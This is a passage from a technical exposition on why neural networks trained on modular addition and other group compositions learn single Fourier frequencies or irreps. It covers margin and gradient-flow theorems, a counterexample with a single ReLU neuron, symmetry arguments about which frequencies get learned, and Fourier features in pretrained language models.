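$$\frac{4}{(p-1)p^2}\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2} |\hat u(k)|\,|\hat v(k)|\,|\hat w(k)|\cos(\varphi_k+\psi_k-\chi_k),$$

where $\varphi_k$, $\psi_k$ and $\chi_k$ are the phases of its left, right and output weights at frequency $k$. The cosine is largest when $\chi_k = \varphi_k+\psi_k$. The contribution multiplies three amplitudes, while the norm adds up their squares, and this difference favours a single frequency. If a share $s$ of the neuron's squared norm goes to one frequency and the rest to another, the contribution is proportional to $s^{3/2}+(1-s)^{3/2}$. That is 1 when one frequency has everything and 0.71 when they share equally.

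The highest wrong logit is at least the average wrong logit, so this calculation gives an upper bound on the margin. Suppose the logits are a weighted average of the waves $\cos(2\pi kt/p)$, where $t=a+b-c$ is the error. Each wave averages $-1/(p-1)$ over the wrong answers, so the highest wrong logit is at least $-1/(p-1)$ and the margin is at most $p/(p-1)$. A network reaches this bound only if the logits are equal for all $t\neq0$. They must then be the indicator of zero plus a constant, which contains every frequency equally. Morwani and colleagues reach the bound with eight neurons per frequency, which gives the width of $4(p-1)$.

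With its layers balanced and its norm set to 1, the memorising network has a margin smaller than the optimum by a factor of about $\sqrt{p/2}$, or about 7.5 for $p=113$.

To test the theorem, Morwani and colleagues trained 500-neuron networks on the complete addition table modulo 71. With squaring neurons and a penalty on the norm above, the margin approached the predicted maximum and almost every neuron's table had a single frequency. With ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, which the theorem doesn't cover, the strongest frequency had about 90% of the power in a typical neuron's table.

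### The margin argument for other groups

For other groups, the theorem assumes that all irreps can be written with real matrices. It also assumes a width of at least $2\sum_\rho d_\rho^3$ and the inequality

$$\sum_{\rho} d_\rho^{3/2}\chi_\rho(g) < 0 \quad\text{for every } g\neq e,$$

where both sums leave out the trivial irrep. The conclusion is the same as before: every neuron's weights come from one non-trivial irrep, and every non-trivial irrep has at least one neuron.

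The inequality comes from the averaging step. If all wrong answers count equally, as they do for addition, the sign irrep is the best choice for every neuron in a network trained on permutations, even though it can't identify the answer. Morwani and colleagues therefore weight the wrong answers by conjugacy class so that all irreps become equally good. The inequality ensures these weights are positive. It holds narrowly for $S_5$, since the sum for a 5-cycle is only −0.30. If it fails, each neuron still has one irrep, but only some irreps appear in the network.

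The theorem includes no condition on the rank of the coefficient matrices, but its proof restricts them. The inequalities that bound a neuron's contribution become equalities only if both input matrices have rank one and the output matrix is a multiple of their product.

### Why many networks use fewer frequencies

The optimum uses every frequency, whereas the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed has five key frequencies out of 56. With equal weights, those five give a margin of $2.41/5 = 0.48$ per unit of amplitude, less than half the best possible margin of 1.01, which all 56 give. The $S_5$ networks are also far from the optimum, since they most often use two irreps and never the six-dimensional one. The theorem doesn't cover these networks because it requires 1,190 neurons and they have 128. When Morwani and colleagues trained 2,000 squaring neurons on $S_5$, all six non-trivial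 irreps appeared.

The norm may be part of the reason. A squaring neuron whose weights have length $r$ produces an output proportional to $r^3$. Under the norm in the theorem, its penalty is also proportional to $r^3$, so spreading the same output over many neurons doesn't increase the total penalty. Under ordinary weight decay, the penalty is proportional to $r^2$. Doubling one neuron's output then multiplies the penalty by 1.59, while adding a second identical neuron doubles it, which favours fewer and larger neurons. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the ReLU network modulo 71 had ordinary weight decay and still used all frequencies about equally.

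Architecture seems to matter more. A trainable embedding table sharply reduces the number of frequencies, and weight decay may explain why, a question McCracken and colleagues left open. Penalising the squared entries of two matrices that are multiplied together amounts to penalising the sum of the singular values of their product, which favours a low-rank product. Each frequency needs two directions, a cosine and a sine, so the penalty would favour few frequencies. This is a conjecture, and the margin theorem doesn't address it.

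The theorem describes global optima in the limit of a vanishing penalty, but gradient descent may not reach one.

### The gradient-flow argument

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He and colleagues, June 2026) studies how the network's parameters change during training. The network has the same form, but each neuron consists of a positive scale and three weight vectors of length 1. Training has two stages. In the first, all scales stay fixed at the same small value while the vectors follow the gradient of the cross-entropy on the complete multiplication table. In the second, only the scales change.

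Small scales keep the logits close to zero, where the cross-entropy is nearly linear in them. The loss on an input is then approximately a constant minus the difference between the correct answer's logit and the average logit. This difference is again a sum over neurons, so each neuron trains as if it were the only one.

Let $A_\rho$, $B_\rho$ and $C_\rho$ be the Fourier coefficients, at the irrep $\rho$, of a neuron's left table, right table and output weights. The theorem covers any finite group and starting vectors drawn uniformly at random. It states that, under the approximate loss, the following happens to every neuron with probability 1:

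1. All coefficients tend to zero except those at one non-trivial irrep and its complex conjugate. (Real weights always use the two together.)
2. The three remaining coefficient matrices have rank one in the limit.
3. They align, meaning that each is a positive multiple of a product of the other two: $C\propto BA$, $A\propto B^*C$ and $B\propto CA^*$, where the star is the conjugate transpose.

The second statement needs an exception for irreps of quaternionic type, such as those of the dicyclic group discussed earlier. In two dimensions, the coefficient of any real function at such an irrep has the form

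$$\begin{pmatrix}\alpha & -\bar\beta\\ \beta & \bar\alpha\end{pmatrix},$$

in a suitable basis. Its determinant is $|\alpha|^2+|\beta|^2$, so the matrix has rank two unless it is zero, and no real weights can reach rank one. This doesn't by itself cast doubt on the claim that a single irrep survives.

### How the proof works

The first step rewrites the training path in terms of the Fourier coefficients. The path then climbs the energy

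$$\Omega = \sum_{\rho\neq 1} d_\rho\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_\rho^*B_\rho A_\rho\big)$$

as steeply as it can while the three vectors keep their length. For modular addition, this is the same sum of threefold products as in the margin argument, up to a constant factor. Each coefficient changes according to

$$\frac{dA_\rho}{dt} \propto B_\rho^*C_\rho - |G|\,\Omega\,A_\rho,$$

and $B_\rho$ and $C_\rho$ obey similar equations. The first term strengthens an irrep that is already strong in the other two vectors. The second keeps the total length constant.

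Training increases the energy until it reaches an equilibrium, and He and colleagues show that it avoids the unwanted equilibria from almost every starting point. If the energy at an equilibrium is positive, the three coefficients are aligned, and all their non-zero singular values are equal. The weights then divide equally among one or more directions, which may belong to one irrep or several. Suppose two directions in irreps of equal dimension have strengths $x$ and $y$ with $x^2+y^2=1$. The energy is proportional to $x^3+y^3$, which is 0.71 at the even split and 1 when either $x$ or $y$ is 1. The even split is therefore unstable, because a small lead for one direction grows. The same competition occurs between irreps and within each irrep, so training settles on a single irrep with coefficients of rank one.

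Unstable equilibria of this kind are strict saddles, meaning the energy curves upwards in at least one direction. The set of starting points that lead to strict saddles has zero volume, so a random start avoids them with probability 1.

Equilibria with negative energy need a different argument. Take the squared norms of two of the coefficients at some irrep, and let $\Delta$ be their difference. It obeys

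$$\Delta(t) = \Delta(0)\exp\Big(-c\int_0^t\Omega(s)\,ds\Big)$$

with a positive constant $c$. If $\Omega$ stayed negative, any initial difference would grow without limit, which is impossible for vectors of length 1. Only starting points where all these differences are exactly zero could end there, and they too have probability zero. The equilibria with zero energy fall under one or the other of these arguments.

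Unlike the margin argument, this proof doesn't assume that training reaches the global maximum. A neuron can reach a higher energy with a one-dimensional irrep than with a larger one, but the flow stops at whichever local maximum it finds. In wide networks trained on $S_4$, He and colleagues found that neurons settled on higher-dimensional irreps more often. They attribute this to the random initial weights, which have more of their norm in those irreps.

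### What the theorem assumes

The proof depends on squaring, because squaring produces the term $2u(a)v(b)w(c)$ in each neuron's output, which makes the energy a threefold product. The same pattern also appears in networks the proof does not cover. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, the predecessor from February 2026, He and colleagues found single frequencies and aligned phases in ReLU networks trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser, without separating directions from scales.

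The small-logit premise has a subtler limitation. He et al. bound the squared distance between the paths of the exact and approximate flows by $a(e^{\kappa t}-1)$, where $a$ is the initial scale and $\kappa$ is of the order of $a\sqrt{|G|}/M$ for $M$ neurons. The bound is useful at any fixed time if $a$ is small enough, but it grows without limit as $t$ increases. Because the theorem concerns the limit of infinite time, it doesn't establish where the exact flow ends, only where the approximate flow does.

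Training on the complete table also removes memorisation and delayed generalisation from the problem. In the $S_5$ network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the standard irrep appeared in the logits long after the network had memorised its training pairs. By then the logits on those pairs were no longer small, and weight decay, which the theorem leaves out, was affecting training. According to the February paper, a network trained on part of the table first memorises through a perturbed form of the same competition, and weight decay then prunes what remains in two stages.

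Under its assumptions, the theorem fits the experiments well. He and colleagues tested it on a non-abelian group of order 21. The group's non-trivial irreps form two complex conjugate pairs, one of dimension one and the other of dimension three. In the strongest neurons, all the weight was in one conjugate pair. The ratio of the second singular value to the first fell towards zero, and accuracy reached 100%.

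### Phase alignment and the abelian predictor

For an abelian group, the coefficients are complex numbers and their alignment is a relation between phases. If both inputs share one table with phase $\varphi$, the output phase $\chi$ should be $2\varphi$, the doubling that Yip and colleagues measured in ReLU transformers. Let $D = 2\varphi-\chi$ be the mismatch. For a neuron that already has a single frequency, the energy is proportional to $\cos D$, and climbing it gives

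$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -\kappa\sin D, \qquad \tan\frac{D(t)}{2} = e^{-\kappa t}\tan\frac{D(0)}{2},$$

with a new positive constant $\kappa$. The mismatch shrinks exponentially unless it starts at exactly half a turn. He and colleagues prove this convergence for neurons whose input and output weights start with equal amplitudes.

They also derive what a very wide network computes after the first stage. The derivation assumes a shared table and an abelian group in which no non-trivial irrep is its own conjugate, which means a group of odd order. The neurons are then spread evenly over all non-trivial irreps and all phases, and the logit of candidate $c$ is proportional to

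$$2\,[c=ab]+[c=a^2]+[c=b^2]+\text{constant},$$

where the brackets are again 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. In additive notation, $a^2$ and $b^2$ are $2a$ and $2b$, so these are the half-height false peaks of the earlier formula for squaring neurons. When $a=b$, all three terms coincide, and the network's margin is four times as large on these pairs as on the others.

The false peaks come from the shared table. By the earlier averaging argument, they vanish if the tables are separate and the phases are independent. He et al. observed such independent phases in networks with separate tables trained modulo 15. They give the same formula, with false peaks, for these networks, but the averaging argument predicts an indicator without false peaks.

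The false peaks don't prevent the loss from approaching zero. If the right answer already has the highest logit on every input, the common scale in the second stage grows at least logarithmically with time, and the loss falls below any $\varepsilon$ after a time of order $|G|/\varepsilon$. He et al. prove this condition on the logits for the abelian groups above, but for non-abelian groups they confirm it only by experiment.

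### A neuron that keeps every frequency

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, August 2026) studies a single ReLU neuron trained on the complete addition table modulo a prime $p\geq5$, with cross-entropy and no weight decay. It shows that the neuron's weights are not almost sure to approach a single frequency, even if at least one input pair activates the neuron at the start.

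The construction starts from

$$u(0)=v(0)=\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad w(0)=-A,$$

with $u$ and $v$ equal to $-B$ at all other numbers and $w$ equal to zero there. If $B>\varepsilon/2$, the pair (0, 0) is the only one that activates the neuron. The right answer for this pair is 0, which has the lowest output weight, so the neuron's activity makes the loss worse.

Gradient descent can repair this in two ways, by reducing the activity $s=u(0)+v(0)$ or by raising $w(0)$. Let $g$ be the amount by which $w(0)$ lies below the other output weights. Memana shows that

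$$g^2-\frac{p}{2(p-1)}s^2$$

stays constant during training. If it is positive at the start, $g$ can't reach zero before $s$ does. The activity therefore reaches zero in finite time, the neuron no longer responds to any input, and its gradient vanishes. All three weight vectors are now a constant plus a spike at 0, and a spike has equal energy at every frequency. Each frequency holds a share of $2/(p-1)$, or 1.8% for $p=113$.

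Starting points close to this one fail in the same way, so the failure has positive probability under random Gaussian weights. An appendix that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana revised adds further cases, including one where the neuron stays active forever but responds to only one entry of the table, and another that covers gradient descent with a fixed step size. The question remains open for activation functions such as softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is positive everywhere.

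This neuron lacks the squaring activation that the premises require. It does train on the full table, and its logits can be made as small as desired by choosing small $\varepsilon$ and $A$. Its weights aren't held at length 1 either, but fixing their length would still leave a zero gradient for a ReLU neuron whose every input is negative. A squaring neuron has a zero gradient only where its input is exactly zero, so all pairs keep influencing its weights. The margin theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires at least $4(p-1)$ neurons.

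The counterexample disproves a claim about almost all starting points but shows little about typical ones. With independent standard normal weights and $p=113$, the probability that exactly one pair activates a neuron at the start is below $10^{-60}$. But neurons can also die from more ordinary starting points. The $S_5$ network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed has two neurons that never fire.

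### Rank-one coefficients and ρ-sets

For irreps that can be written with real matrices, the theorem by He and colleagues determines the form of a neuron almost completely. Rank one and alignment together mean that there are unit vectors $p$, $q$ and $r$ with $A=pq^\top$, $B=rp^\top$ and $C=rq^\top$, up to scale. The neuron's three functions are then

$$l(x)=q^\top\rho(x)p, \qquad r(y)=p^\top\rho(y)r, \qquad u(z)=q^\top\rho(z)r.$$

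With $q=v$, $p=a$ and $r=-w$, these are exactly the formulas that Wu and colleagues extracted by regression from ReLU networks trained on $S_5$. The theorem derives the same formulas for squaring neurons.

The agreement holds only for single neurons. In the ρ-set circuit, all neurons for one irrep share the vector $a$, and $v$ and $w$ come from a small set that the irrep permutes. The energy doesn't favour such vectors, because it is the same for all unit vectors $p$, $q$ and $r$. Consistent rotations of the coefficient matrices change neither the energy nor the distribution of the random initial weights, so in the small-logit flow the three vectors should end up independent and uniformly distributed over all directions. He et al. list the final distribution for higher-dimensional irreps as an open problem. For real irreps, this symmetry seems to settle the distribution of directions, but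 not how often neurons end up with each irrep.

With such vectors, a wide layer of squaring neurons multiplies matrices. The average of $pp^\top$ is the identity matrix divided by $d$, so averaging $l(x)r(y)$ over $p$ leaves $q^\top\rho(x)\rho(y)r/d$. Multiplying by $u(z)$ and averaging over $q$ and $r$ as well gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(l(x)+r(y)\big)^2u(z)\Big] = \frac{2}{d^3}\,\chi_\rho(xyz^{-1}),$$

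because the two squared terms cancel when $q$ or $r$ changes sign. These are the logits that Chughtai and colleagues proposed for GCR.

But neurons with random vectors aren't coset-concentrated. For the standard irrep of $S_5$, a typical choice of $p$ and $q$ gives a different value for each of the 120 permutations, whereas Stander and colleagues found that most trained neurons take only a few values. The theory therefore explains why neurons are irrep-sparse but not why they are coset-concentrated.

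Cosets may appear partly because they need fewer neurons. Averaging over random directions takes many neurons, while the five vectors of the standard irrep make the sum exact with 25. The cosets also seem to form later in training than the phase the theorem covers, since the neuron that Stander and colleagues followed became sharply coset-concentrated only after 100,000 steps. The 45 networks that don't fit the ρ-set description seem to lie between random directions and cosets. In some of them, $a$ differs from neuron to neuron, as it would in the small-logit flow, but these vectors all lie in one plane, which independent random vectors in four dimensions would not.

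## Why the particular frequencies are arbitrary

The margin and gradient-flow arguments explain why a neuron ends up with a single frequency, but not which one. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 learned different key frequencies with different seeds. A symmetry of the group proves that this task favours no frequency over another. Other groups have less symmetry, and networks trained on them may learn some irreps more often than others.

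### Relabelling a group

An automorphism of a group is a one-to-one relabelling $\alpha$ of its elements that preserves products, meaning $\alpha(xy) = \alpha(x)\alpha(y)$. The automorphisms of $C_n$ multiply every element by a fixed number that shares no factor with $n$ other than 1. For example, multiplying by 2 modulo 7 turns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 into 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5. The sum 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 6 + 3 = 2, which also holds modulo 7.

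Relabelling the group elements can change the frequency of a wave. Replacing $x$ by $2x$ in $\cos(2\pi kx/7)$ doubles the frequency $k$, so 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 4, and 3 becomes 6. Since $k$ and $-k$ modulo 7 give the same wave, 4 counts as 3 and 6 counts as 1. In any group, replacing $\rho(x)$ by $\rho(\alpha(x))$, where $\rho$ is an irrep and $\alpha$ is an automorphism, gives an irrep of the same dimension. It may be the same irrep in a different basis or a different irrep.

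### The symmetry argument

Suppose we relabel everything in a training run: the inputs, the answers, the initial weights and the training split. The argument has three premises.

1. Relabelling leaves the task unchanged. If $xy = z$, then $\alpha(x)\alpha(y) = \alpha(z)$, so the relabelled multiplication table has the same entries in a different order.
2. The relabelled initial weights and training split are exactly as likely as the original ones. This holds if the weights for all elements come from the same distribution and the split is random.
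3. The optimiser applies the same rule to every weight. Gradient descent does this, and so does AdamW, which scales each weight's step by that weight's own gradient history.

The relabelled run then goes through the same steps as the original, with the same loss at each step, and ends with the relabelled weights. If a run modulo 7 ends with frequency 1, its relabelled counterpart ends with frequency 2. Since the two starting points are equally likely, networks learn the two frequencies equally often across seeds. The same holds for any two irreps related by an automorphism. This argument is a proof, so the observed counts can differ only by chance or because a premise fails.

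Modulo 113, some automorphism turns any given frequency into any other, so all 56 are equivalent. Every trained network also has counterparts with other frequencies that perform exactly as well on the complete table. This equivalence doesn't extend to sets of frequencies, because an automorphism multiplies all the frequencies in a set by the same number and preserves their ratios. It sorts the 1,540 pairs of frequencies modulo 113 into 28 classes, whose margins differ widely:

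| Pair of frequencies, $p = 113$ | Margin at equal weight |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.0077 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.045 |
| 14 and 35 | 0.045 |
| 1 and 15 | 0.17 |

The second and third pairs are in the same class, since multiplying 2 and 5 by 7 gives 14 and 35. Training could therefore favour the pair 1 and 15 over the pair 1 and 2, even though it favours no individual frequency.

### Groups with less symmetry

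Modulo 12, the only automorphisms are multiplication by 1, 5, 7 and 11. Multiplying by 5 swaps frequencies 1 and 5 and leaves the others unchanged, up to sign.

| Frequencies | Largest common divisor with 12 | Wave repeats every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 1 | 12 steps |
| 2 | 2 | 6 steps |
| 3 | 3 | 4 steps |
| 4 | 4 | 3 steps |
| 6 | 6 | 2 steps |

For general $n$, some automorphism of $C_n$ maps one frequency to another exactly when both have the same greatest common divisor with $n$. The argument predicts equal counts for frequencies in the same class, but it does not predict how counts compare between classes. It is therefore compatible with the finding that networks trained modulo 66 tend to use frequencies that share a factor with 66.

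For $S_5$, the argument makes no prediction about irreps. An automorphism preserves each element's order, which is the smallest positive power that gives the identity, and maps each conjugacy class to a class of the same size. No two classes in $S_5$ share both size and order. For example, swaps and products of two separate swaps both have order 2, but there are 10 of the first and 15 of the second. Every automorphism therefore maps each class to itself and leaves every character unchanged. Multiplying the standard irrep by the sign gives another four-dimensional irrep, but no relabelling turns one into the other, so the argument is compatible with networks learning the standard irrep more often, as they do.

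The same reasoning covers all seven groups in the survey by Chughtai and colleagues:

| Group | Irreps that networks should learn equally often |
|---|---|
| $C_{113}$ | All 56 frequencies |
| $C_{118}$ | The 29 even frequencies; separately, the 29 odd ones other than 59 |
| $D_{59}$ | All 29 two-dimensional irreps |
| $D_{61}$ | All 30 two-dimensional irreps |
| $A_5$ | The two three-dimensional irreps |
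| $S_5$ | None |
| $S_6$ | Two pairs of five-dimensional irreps and one pair of ten-dimensional irreps |

$S_6$ is the only symmetric group with an automorphism that isn't conjugation by one of its elements. Six objects form 15 pairs, and there are exactly six ways to sort these pairs into five groups so that the three pairs in each group cover all six objects. Permuting the objects also permutes the six sortings. The automorphism replaces each permutation of the objects with the corresponding permutation of the sortings, and it turns a single swap into a product of three separate swaps.

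This automorphism exchanges the standard irrep with another five-dimensional irrep, whose character on swaps is −1 instead of 3. The standard irrep looks simpler to a person because it records where each object goes. A network with one-hot inputs has no information about the objects, so it should learn both irreps equally often. In terms of cosets, neurons that track where one object goes should be as common as neurons that track where one sorting goes.

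The survey's four seeds per architecture are too few to test this. The 100 networks that Stander and colleagues trained on $S_6$ would be enough for a first test, since a count over 100 independent networks has a standard error of at most 5.

### Shifts and phases

A similar argument shows that the individual phases are arbitrary. In a network with separate input tables, replacing $x$ by $x+s$, $y$ by $y+t$ and the answer $z$ by $z+s+t$ keeps correct answers correct, so the three premises still hold. At frequency $k$, with $\omega = 2\pi k/n$, this change increases the two input phases by $\omega s$ and $\omega t$, and the output phase by $\omega(s+t)$. Every such shift therefore preserves the rule that the output phase equals the sum of the input phases.

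Modulo 113, the shifts rotate a phase in steps of about 3.2 degrees, so a neuron's phase must be almost equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle. The argument is weaker for frequencies that share a factor with the modulus. At frequency 3 modulo 12, for example, the steps are 90 degrees, so phases could cluster around four evenly spaced values.

A shift rotates all phases of a given frequency and table by the same angle, so it leaves the phase differences between neurons unchanged. Symmetry therefore doesn't explain why the phases within one network balance. Balance requires either many neurons that start independently or further training that spaces out their phases.

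For a non-abelian group, the corresponding change replaces $x$ with $gx$, $y$ with $yh$ and $z$ with $gzh$. In the $\rho$-set circuit, this change moves the vectors $v$ and $w$ to other members of the set. Some of the $S_5$ networks that Wu and colleagues examined lack neurons for some pairs $(v,w)$. For the standard irrep, these changes can turn any pair into any other, so across seeds every pair is equally likely to be missing.

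### What decides a single run

If the outcome is arbitrary across seeds, something in each run must still determine it. In their February paper on modular addition, He and colleagues trace the choice to a competition between frequencies inside each neuron. Let $A$ be the amplitude of a frequency in the input weights, $B$ its amplitude in the output weights, and $D$ the phase mismatch defined earlier, twice the input phase minus the output phase. For squaring neurons with a shared input table and very small weights, each frequency obeys

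$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 2pAB\cos D,\qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = pA^2\cos D,\qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = -p\Big(4B+\frac{A^2}{B}\Big)\sin D.$$

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its equations for the two separate phases give a plus sign.) No frequency appears in another's equations, so at this stage frequencies compete only through how fast they grow. Frequencies with larger amplitudes grow and align faster. If the mismatch starts above 90 degrees, its cosine is negative and the amplitudes shrink before they grow.

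These equations show how much each advantage matters. If both amplitudes start at the same value $A_0$, the solution diverges in finite time. In a real network, the approximation fails before then, but the divergence time still indicates which frequency leads.

| Initial mismatch | Time to diverge, in units of $1/(pA_0)$ | Extra amplitude needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.62 | None |
| 60° | 0.67 | 8% |
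| 90° | 0.75 | 21% |
| 120° | 0.90 | 44% |

A small initial advantage is enough for one frequency to dominate. If two frequencies start perfectly aligned and one has a 10% larger amplitude, the smaller amplitude has grown only about ninefold by the time the larger one diverges.

He and colleagues prove one half of this: among frequencies that start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest mismatch wins. In their June paper, He and colleagues prove the other half for abelian groups of odd order. They keep the length of the weight vectors fixed and assume that all phases start aligned and that each irrep has matching input and output amplitudes. For two non-trivial irreps with amplitudes $A_j$ and $A_k$, the equations then give

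$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{A_j}{A_k} = c\,(A_j-A_k)$$

with a positive constant $c$. Any lead therefore grows, and the irrep with the largest initial amplitude wins. A near tie delays the outcome without changing it.

### Uniform selection

In a very wide network, the many small competitions even out, which explains why neurons spread equally over the non-trivial irreps, as He and colleagues prove for abelian groups of odd order. In their experiment modulo 15 with 1,024 neurons, every frequency had nearly the same number of neurons.

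The theorem gives a stronger result than relabelling can. Relabelling the group by an automorphism only exchanges frequencies that have the same greatest common divisor with 15, so it leaves the seven frequencies in three separate classes: 1, 2, 4 and 7; 3 and 6; and 5 alone. Under the theorem, all seven are equally likely because the approximate equations have the same form for every frequency. For example, exchanging frequencies 1 and 5 is a symmetry of these equations, although no relabelling of the group produces it.

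The extra symmetry requires stronger assumptions. Exchanging frequencies 1 and 5 rotates the space of weights instead of permuting its coordinates, so the initial distribution and the optimiser must behave the same in rotated coordinates. Gradient flow and a uniform distribution on a sphere meet this requirement, but AdamW doesn't. The derivation also assumes training on the complete table and logits near zero. Equality between different classes is therefore less likely to hold in practice than equality within a class.

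### Which frequencies survive

The theorems treat each neuron separately, but in a network with a trainable embedding the neurons share their input features. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies the choice of frequencies across the whole embedding. Its networks, trained on addition modulo 59, concatenate the 128-dimensional embeddings of $a$ and $b$ and pass them through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. At the start of training, all 29 frequencies have roughly similar strength in the embedding. By the end, only three to five remain, and the others have decayed almost to zero.

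For each of ten random starting embeddings, the researchers trained 50 networks, each with new random weights in the other layers and a new training split. Fixing the starting embedding deliberately breaks the second premise of the symmetry argument, since a relabelled embedding can no longer occur. Some frequencies then survived more often than others, and their survival rates had a correlation of 0.85 with their initial strength, measured by the squared Fourier coefficient of each frequency in the embedding.

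A correlation could have another cause, so Ding and colleagues also changed the strength of one frequency directly and left the rest of the embedding alone. That frequency survived in nearly every run when it was much stronger than average, and rarely when it was much weaker. This is good evidence that the initial embedding influences which frequencies survive, but it doesn't fully determine them, because the strongest sometimes die out. This may be because, according to the race equations, the weights in the later layers affect how well each frequency starts out aligned, and those weights varied between runs.

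Frequencies whose strength holds up best in the first few steps also survive more often. A linear classifier that uses early strength and its rate of change separates survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But only three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, so unless the two groups were balanced first, predicting that none survive would be about as accurate, at 83% to 90%.

Other experiments show that frequencies also depend on one another. Ding and colleagues trained a network, identified its two strongest final frequencies, and restarted training with all others deleted from the initial embedding. The network solved the task with only those two and reached a loss of about $10^{-7}$. When they kept two random frequencies instead, the network had difficulty learning the task and ended with at least three circles, so training had revived some frequencies that started at zero. They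 conclude that the initial embedding makes certain frequencies fitter. Two random frequencies may also do worse because their ratio puts them in a class of pairs with a small margin.

A linear equation, $dx/dt = Mx + b$, closely fits the strengths $x$ of all frequencies during the first 1,000 steps, even when most entries of the matrix $M$ are zero. The remaining entries suggest that some pairs of frequencies help each other while others compete. A close fit to individual runs doesn't establish a mechanism, but symmetry provides a test. Averaged over fully random seeds, the entry that links two frequencies should depend only on their ratio, so the entry for 1 and 2 should equal the one for 5 and 10.

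The symmetry argument doesn't determine how many frequencies survive. Ding and colleagues found that the number rises with the embedding dimension and with the modulus, and falls as weight decay increases from zero. Without weight decay all frequencies survive, but the network fails to generalise.

### An encoding that favours some frequencies

One-hot inputs make the elements interchangeable. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general encoding that can remove this symmetry. The encoding represents each $a$ by a chosen signal of $p$ numbers, shifted $a$ places around the circle. Given the signals for $a$ and $b$, the network must produce the signal for $a+b$. One-hot encoding is the special case of a signal with a single spike.

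In one experiment modulo 20, the signal consisted of three waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and Fourier coefficients of sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. A network of 18 squaring neurons, trained from small weights, learned the frequencies in that order.

Their theory explains the order by dividing training into two alternating stages. First, neurons with negligible output rotate towards weights that correlate with the remaining error. This correlation is called utility. Once a neuron grows large enough to affect the output, the active neurons adjust together and the loss drops. The highest utility available at a frequency is proportional to the cube of its coefficient in the signal, so the three frequencies start with utilities in the ratio 64 : 8 : 1. After the network learns one frequency, the remaining error no longer contains it, and the network learns the frequency with the next largest coefficient.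 In theory, the three steps remove 76%, 19% and 5% of the initial loss.

The first premise of the symmetry argument fails here. Multiplying by 3 modulo 20 is an automorphism, and it turns frequency 1 into 3. But relabelling the positions this way also moves the signal's largest wave from frequency 1 to frequency 3, so the relabelled task has different inputs and outputs. With one-hot inputs, networks must learn frequencies 1 and 3 equally often, whereas with this signal they learn 1 first. The late learning of frequency 5 is weaker evidence, because 5 shares a factor with 20 and no automorphism exchanges it with 1 or 3.

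The theory of Kunin and colleagues also covers one-hot inputs. The Fourier coefficients of a one-hot input all have size 1, so the highest utility is the same at every frequency, and the order in which the network learns the frequencies depends on the initial weights.

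## Group structure in language models and longer compositions

A pretrained language model learns about numbers from ordinary text, where they aren't interchangeable. Some numbers are much more common than others, and people write all of them with the same ten digits. The tasks also differ from those of the small networks, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around and tracking a series of events means combining many steps instead of two. Fourier features appear in language models too, but their periods depend on how people write numbers.

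### Periods tied to the decimal system

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on short word problems that add two numbers up to 260. The model solved 99.7% of unseen problems. They then computed the Fourier transform of each layer's contribution to the logits of the possible answers. The contributions of both the attention and MLP layers have strong components with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, as do the model's number embeddings.

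All four waves repeat every ten numbers, so they are irreps of $C_{10}$ and depend only on the last digit. If the model used nothing else, 98, 108 and 118 would score equally, because their differences lie in the kernel of all four irreps. Slower waves have to supply the answer's rough size. Zhou and colleagues tested these separate roles by filtering out either the slow waves or the fast ones, with the boundary at a period of about 10. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

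| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLP layers only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing slow waves from the MLP layers causes errors of 10, 50 or 100 but leaves the last digit correct. Removing fast waves from the attention layers causes errors smaller than 6. The estimate of the answer's size therefore comes mostly from the MLP layers, and the last digit comes mostly from the attention layers. The MLP layers must also contribute to the last digit, since removing fast waves from both kinds of layer lowers accuracy much more than removing them from the attention layers alone.

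In modular addition, training on the task alone is enough to produce waves, but here the useful waves came from pretraining. GPT-2-XL trained from random weights on the same problems reached 94.4% accuracy without any fast waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% with frozen number embeddings from a pretrained model.

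*Convergent Evolution* (2026) traces the periodic features in number embeddings back to the training text. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in the embeddings of transformers, other language-model architectures and classical word-embedding methods. They also appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text, presumably because people favour round numbers.

Modulo 10, multiplying by 3 exchanges the waves with periods 10 and 10/3, so small networks with one-hot inputs must learn both equally often. This symmetry argument doesn't make the periods in language models arbitrary. In GPT-2-XL, period 10 stands out, while 10/3 isn't among the peaks that Zhou and colleagues list. Relabelling every number in a text corpus would change which numbers are common, so the relabelled corpus isn't an equally likely training set. Ordinary addition also has little symmetry. Apart from leaving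 every integer unchanged, the only relabelling that preserves sums is reversing every sign, which leaves each wave's period the same.

The notation can matter more than the group that defines the task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B adds hours, days and months. Months form the group $C_{12}$, which has no irrep with period 10, but Llama first computes the ordinary sum with base-10 Fourier features and then converts it to a period of 7, 12 or 24. For four months after October, it would compute 14 and convert that to 2, or February. A set of 28 neurons writes to the Fourier features. The analysis covers only this model, and other transformers can do modular addition in a single step.

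### From two numbers to their sum

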